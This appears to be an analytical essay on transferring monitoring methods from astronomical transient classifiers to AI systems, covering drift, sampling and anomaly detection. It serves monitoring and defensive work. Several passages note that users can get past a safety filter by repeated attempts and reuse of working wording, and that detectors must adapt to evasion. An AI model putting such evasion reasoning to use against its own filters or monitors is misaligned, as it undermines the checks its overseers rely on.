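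A change of policy can therefore look like a fall in quality. If a new policy makes 1% of previously acceptable answers unacceptable, the error rate rises from 2% to about 3%, although the system behaves as before. A new reviewer who wrongly rejects one acceptable answer in 100 would have the same effect. The team can distinguish these grading changes from a real fall in quality by having its current reviewers regrade a sample of old answers under the current policy.

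Astronomers face a similar problem when they ask whether an object is interesting. *SNAD* (2026), a paper by a group that searches for unusual objects, says that the definition of an anomaly depends on the expert and the task, so the group has split its work into several projects. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) compared three programs that learn from expert feedback, using the same features of the same objects. Protege found the most anomalies in one dataset, while PineForest adapted fastest to what the expert wanted in another. A company that trains a detector on reviewers' judgments of "harmful" answers should expect its results to depend on both the reviewers and the software.

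### What makes the data change

In astronomy, the data can change even when the objects are the same. *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (2026) tested a classifier on 1,555 objects using brightness measurements from two sources. One source had a median of 26 detections per object within 100 days, and the other had 93. With the denser data, the false-alarm rate, nominally 1%, rose from 0.6% to 2.4%. Sets of possible classes that should have contained the true class 90% of the time did so for only 83% of objects.

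Retraining on the denser data restored the false-alarm rate, but the system no longer flagged a gamma-ray burst it had previously flagged. A team concerned only with the average would consider the retraining a success, but astronomers looking for rare explosions may care more about the missed burst than the corrected rate.

New instruments and software have similar effects. *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes* (2026) applied a classifier that separates real detections from false ones to a different telescope from the one it was built for. Its accuracy on 603 detections was 91.5%, and additional training for the new telescope raised it to 97.3%. Any change to the algorithms or settings of the image-processing software also usually requires retraining the classifier, according to *The IPAC Image Subtraction and Discovery Pipeline* (2016).

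Version changes are common in both fields, but astronomers are more likely to know about them. An observatory can tell brokers when it replaces its software, whereas a language model's provider may change the model without telling users. Astronomical inputs are also more stable. A type Ia supernova in 2035 should look much like one in 2026 through the same telescope, but by then people may ask AI systems to do tasks that nobody asks for now. The label-shift correction assumes that each class looks the same as before, which is more plausible for a stable telescope than for a general-purpose assistant.

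### Stars do not react, but people do

A classifier's flag does not change a star, but it may influence the people who label the data. BTSbot is a program that picks out bright transients from ZTF alerts and requests spectra of them. *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot* (2024) tested it on alerts from the 41 days between the end of its training data and its first day in use. The test ended there partly because human scanners could later see BTSbot's choices, which might influence their own. Agreement between the scanners and the program would then have been weaker evidence that either was right.

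In *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy*, Bom, Mahabal and colleagues (2026) point out that decisions about which objects to observe affect what data are available later. If a classifier gives unusual supernovae low priority, astronomers take few spectra of them, and the next version of the classifier has few examples to learn from.

Users of an AI system can change its inputs. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts to obtain a forbidden answer. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the wording that worked. The filter may then stop far fewer than 90% of later attempts. Conformal p-values would not prevent this, because they limit only false alarms on ordinary requests.

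### Simulations and known noise

Astronomers can test their classifiers on simulated data. *Beyond the Final Label* (2026) explains that the PLAsTiCC contest used complete light curves, whereas real brokers must classify partial ones that grow from night to night. Its successor, ELAsTiCC, tested the whole process in real time. According to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration*, the brokers processed millions of ELAsTiCC alerts and reported their probabilities in a standard format, which makes it possible to compare very different classifiers.

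Astronomers can use physics to constrain simulated supernovae, but no comparable theory predicts what users will ask an AI system. Developers can have a language model generate requests, but they need real requests to judge whether the generated ones are realistic. Telescope measurements also come with estimated errors, so a detector can distinguish an unusual brightness from measurement noise. An AI system's answers don't come with comparable error estimates, and sampling several answers to the same request only partly makes up for this.

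Unlike astronomers, AI developers can repeat an event. A supernova explodes once, but a team can send the same 10,000 requests to an old and a new version of a system. If the versions differ on 300 answers, checking those 300 gives the exact difference in their error counts on the full set, because the other 9,700 answers are the same and add equally to both totals. For free text, the team first has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. The comparison also cannot show how either version would handle a new kind of request.

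### Where the two tasks overlap

Astronomers also monitor their classifiers. On recent alerts, BTSbot's completeness was 98.7%, compared with 100% on older test data. Its purity under the looser of two selection rules was 81.0%, compared with 84.6%. The BTSbot team concluded that no shift had affected its performance. But the 81.0% comes from only 184 selected objects, so its standard error is about three percentage points. The test could have missed a real fall in purity of a few points, just as a small sample could miss the rise from 2% to 3% in the AI example.

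*BTSbot* (2023) reports that the team had also obtained a large amount of observing time for a less selective check, to build a sample of spectra meant to represent the program's unbiased performance.

*Leveraging Multimodality for Real-Time Classification of Transients and Variables* (2026) describes ORACLE-2, a classifier that has run on live ZTF alerts since 15 May 2026. Its developers expected it to perform worse on live alerts than in tests because the live objects are fainter and ZTF has changed how often it observes. They measured its performance until 11 June and found no catastrophic drop. They plan to monitor it continuously and retrain it periodically.

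Repeated tests can also expose software faults. When Möller and colleagues ran active learning live, they retested both their classifier and a comparison classifier, trained on labels from other groups, on the same independent set after each retraining. The comparison classifier's performance dropped sharply near the end because the software had failed to extract features from two light curves.

Outsiders can monitor a broker much as users monitor a language model. Cotter, Martin-Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for the early classification of broad-lined Ic supernovae*, checked the labels from the broker ALeRCE every day for four months. They were interested in type Ibc supernovae, explosions of massive stars that have lost their outer layers. The labels of many objects switched back and forth, sometimes months after the first detection. In an earlier sample, 77.8% of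 the objects that ALeRCE had labelled type Ibc officially belonged to another class.

These findings show that the labels were unreliable, but not that ALeRCE's probabilities were badly calibrated. Among objects with a probability above 0.45, 57.9% were mislabelled. Since the probabilities rarely exceeded about 0.6, a calibrated classifier would also have been wrong about half the time. A label may also change for a good reason, because new measurements should alter the probability.

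AI developers look for rare events as well as changes in the average. OpenAI's monitor for long agent sessions, for example, checks for single sequences of actions that nobody would have approved. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a model's internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from its training environment. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods could be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

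Searching for rare harmful outputs is therefore more like a broker's anomaly search than like measuring an error rate. A team should choose its method based on whether it wants to find those outputs or measure an error rate.

### Has anyone transferred the methods?

As of early October 2026, no published study seems to have taken a method from an astronomical broker and tested it on the outputs of a general AI system. Bom and colleagues expect methods developed for the LSST to be useful well beyond astronomy. They mention particle physics, designing biological sequences and placing environmental sensors, but not monitoring AI. *Coniferest* (2024) presents general-purpose software for finding anomalies with expert feedback, but all the successes it reports are in astronomy.

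AI safety researchers have proposed similar systems without starting from astronomy. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds such research, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposed a system that would compute an anomaly score for each object it detects, raise an alarm above a threshold and then take a safe action chosen in advance. A research plan in the institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* would combine anomaly scores with conformal prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as part of showing that an autonomous system is safe throughout its life.

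Astronomers also use language models to classify their data. *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (2025) found that language models could approach the performance of a specialised network in telling real detections from artefacts in three surveys. A second language model checked whether the first one's output was coherent and flagged problematic cases. AstroAI, a research group at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, reports using language-model agents to judge possible anomalies among about 400,000 light curves. After 50 rounds, the system had identified 24 high-confidence anomalies. Astronomers who use such systems will have to monitor the language model's judgments as well as their own data.

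### Which methods carry over

No trials have directly tested whether these methods transfer, so any judgment must rest on the assumptions behind each one. The table covers methods used in astronomy and general statistical methods.

| Method | Does it transfer? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks and prediction-powered inference | As they stand | Reviewers must apply a fixed definition of an error |
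| Sequential tests of the error rate | As they stand | Labels must keep arriving from representative cases |
| Reliability diagrams and calibration tests | As they stand for yes-or-no predictions | Free text needs a stated probability and a clear right or wrong |
| Bayesian networks and ensembles | With changes | Language models usually need repeated answers instead of repeated networks |
| Conformal p-values | With changes | Each new version needs new calibration examples |
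| Nightly list of top anomalies | With changes | It can find rare harms but cannot estimate an error rate |
| Active learning and expert feedback | With changes | Reviewers need a written policy, and measuring performance needs separate random cases |
| Injected events | With changes | Developers can insert known failures, but not unknown ones |
| Predicting the next measurement | Only with many similar series | One system has only one history |
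| Physical simulations and supernova templates | No | No physical theory describes users or their requests |

The sampling methods transfer because their formulas don't depend on what is being checked. The formula for the rise from 2% to 3%, for example, would be the same for misclassified stars. But it assumes that the cases are independent, which is often false for messages from the same conversation. If a team checks 20 messages from each of 50 conversations, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 messages are only about as informative as 208 independent ones. Sampling one message from each of 1,000 conversations would avoid this loss.

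Conformal p-values have the same problem, so an operator should usually score whole conversations or agent sessions. The operator also has to recalibrate after each update, because the FLARE result showed that a change in the data alone can quadruple the false-alarm rate. A batch test such as D3M, from Nguyen and colleagues, judges a group of inputs together, which suits quality monitoring better than flagging each input. But the operator still has to check the test's alarms against some labels.

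A nightly list like Fink's would suit a small team that reviews possible misuse. Ten cases a day is manageable, and finding one serious case may justify many false alarms. The team would have to add some random cases to the list to learn what the detector misses, and change the detector when users learn to evade it.

The light-curve predictors are harder to transfer. Muthukrishna and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples of each class, whereas a team that monitors one system has a single series of daily error rates, perhaps with only one or two past failures. But a provider with thousands of business customers could treat each customer's daily usage as a separate light curve, learn what is normal for similar customers, and flag an account whose usage suddenly departs from the prediction.
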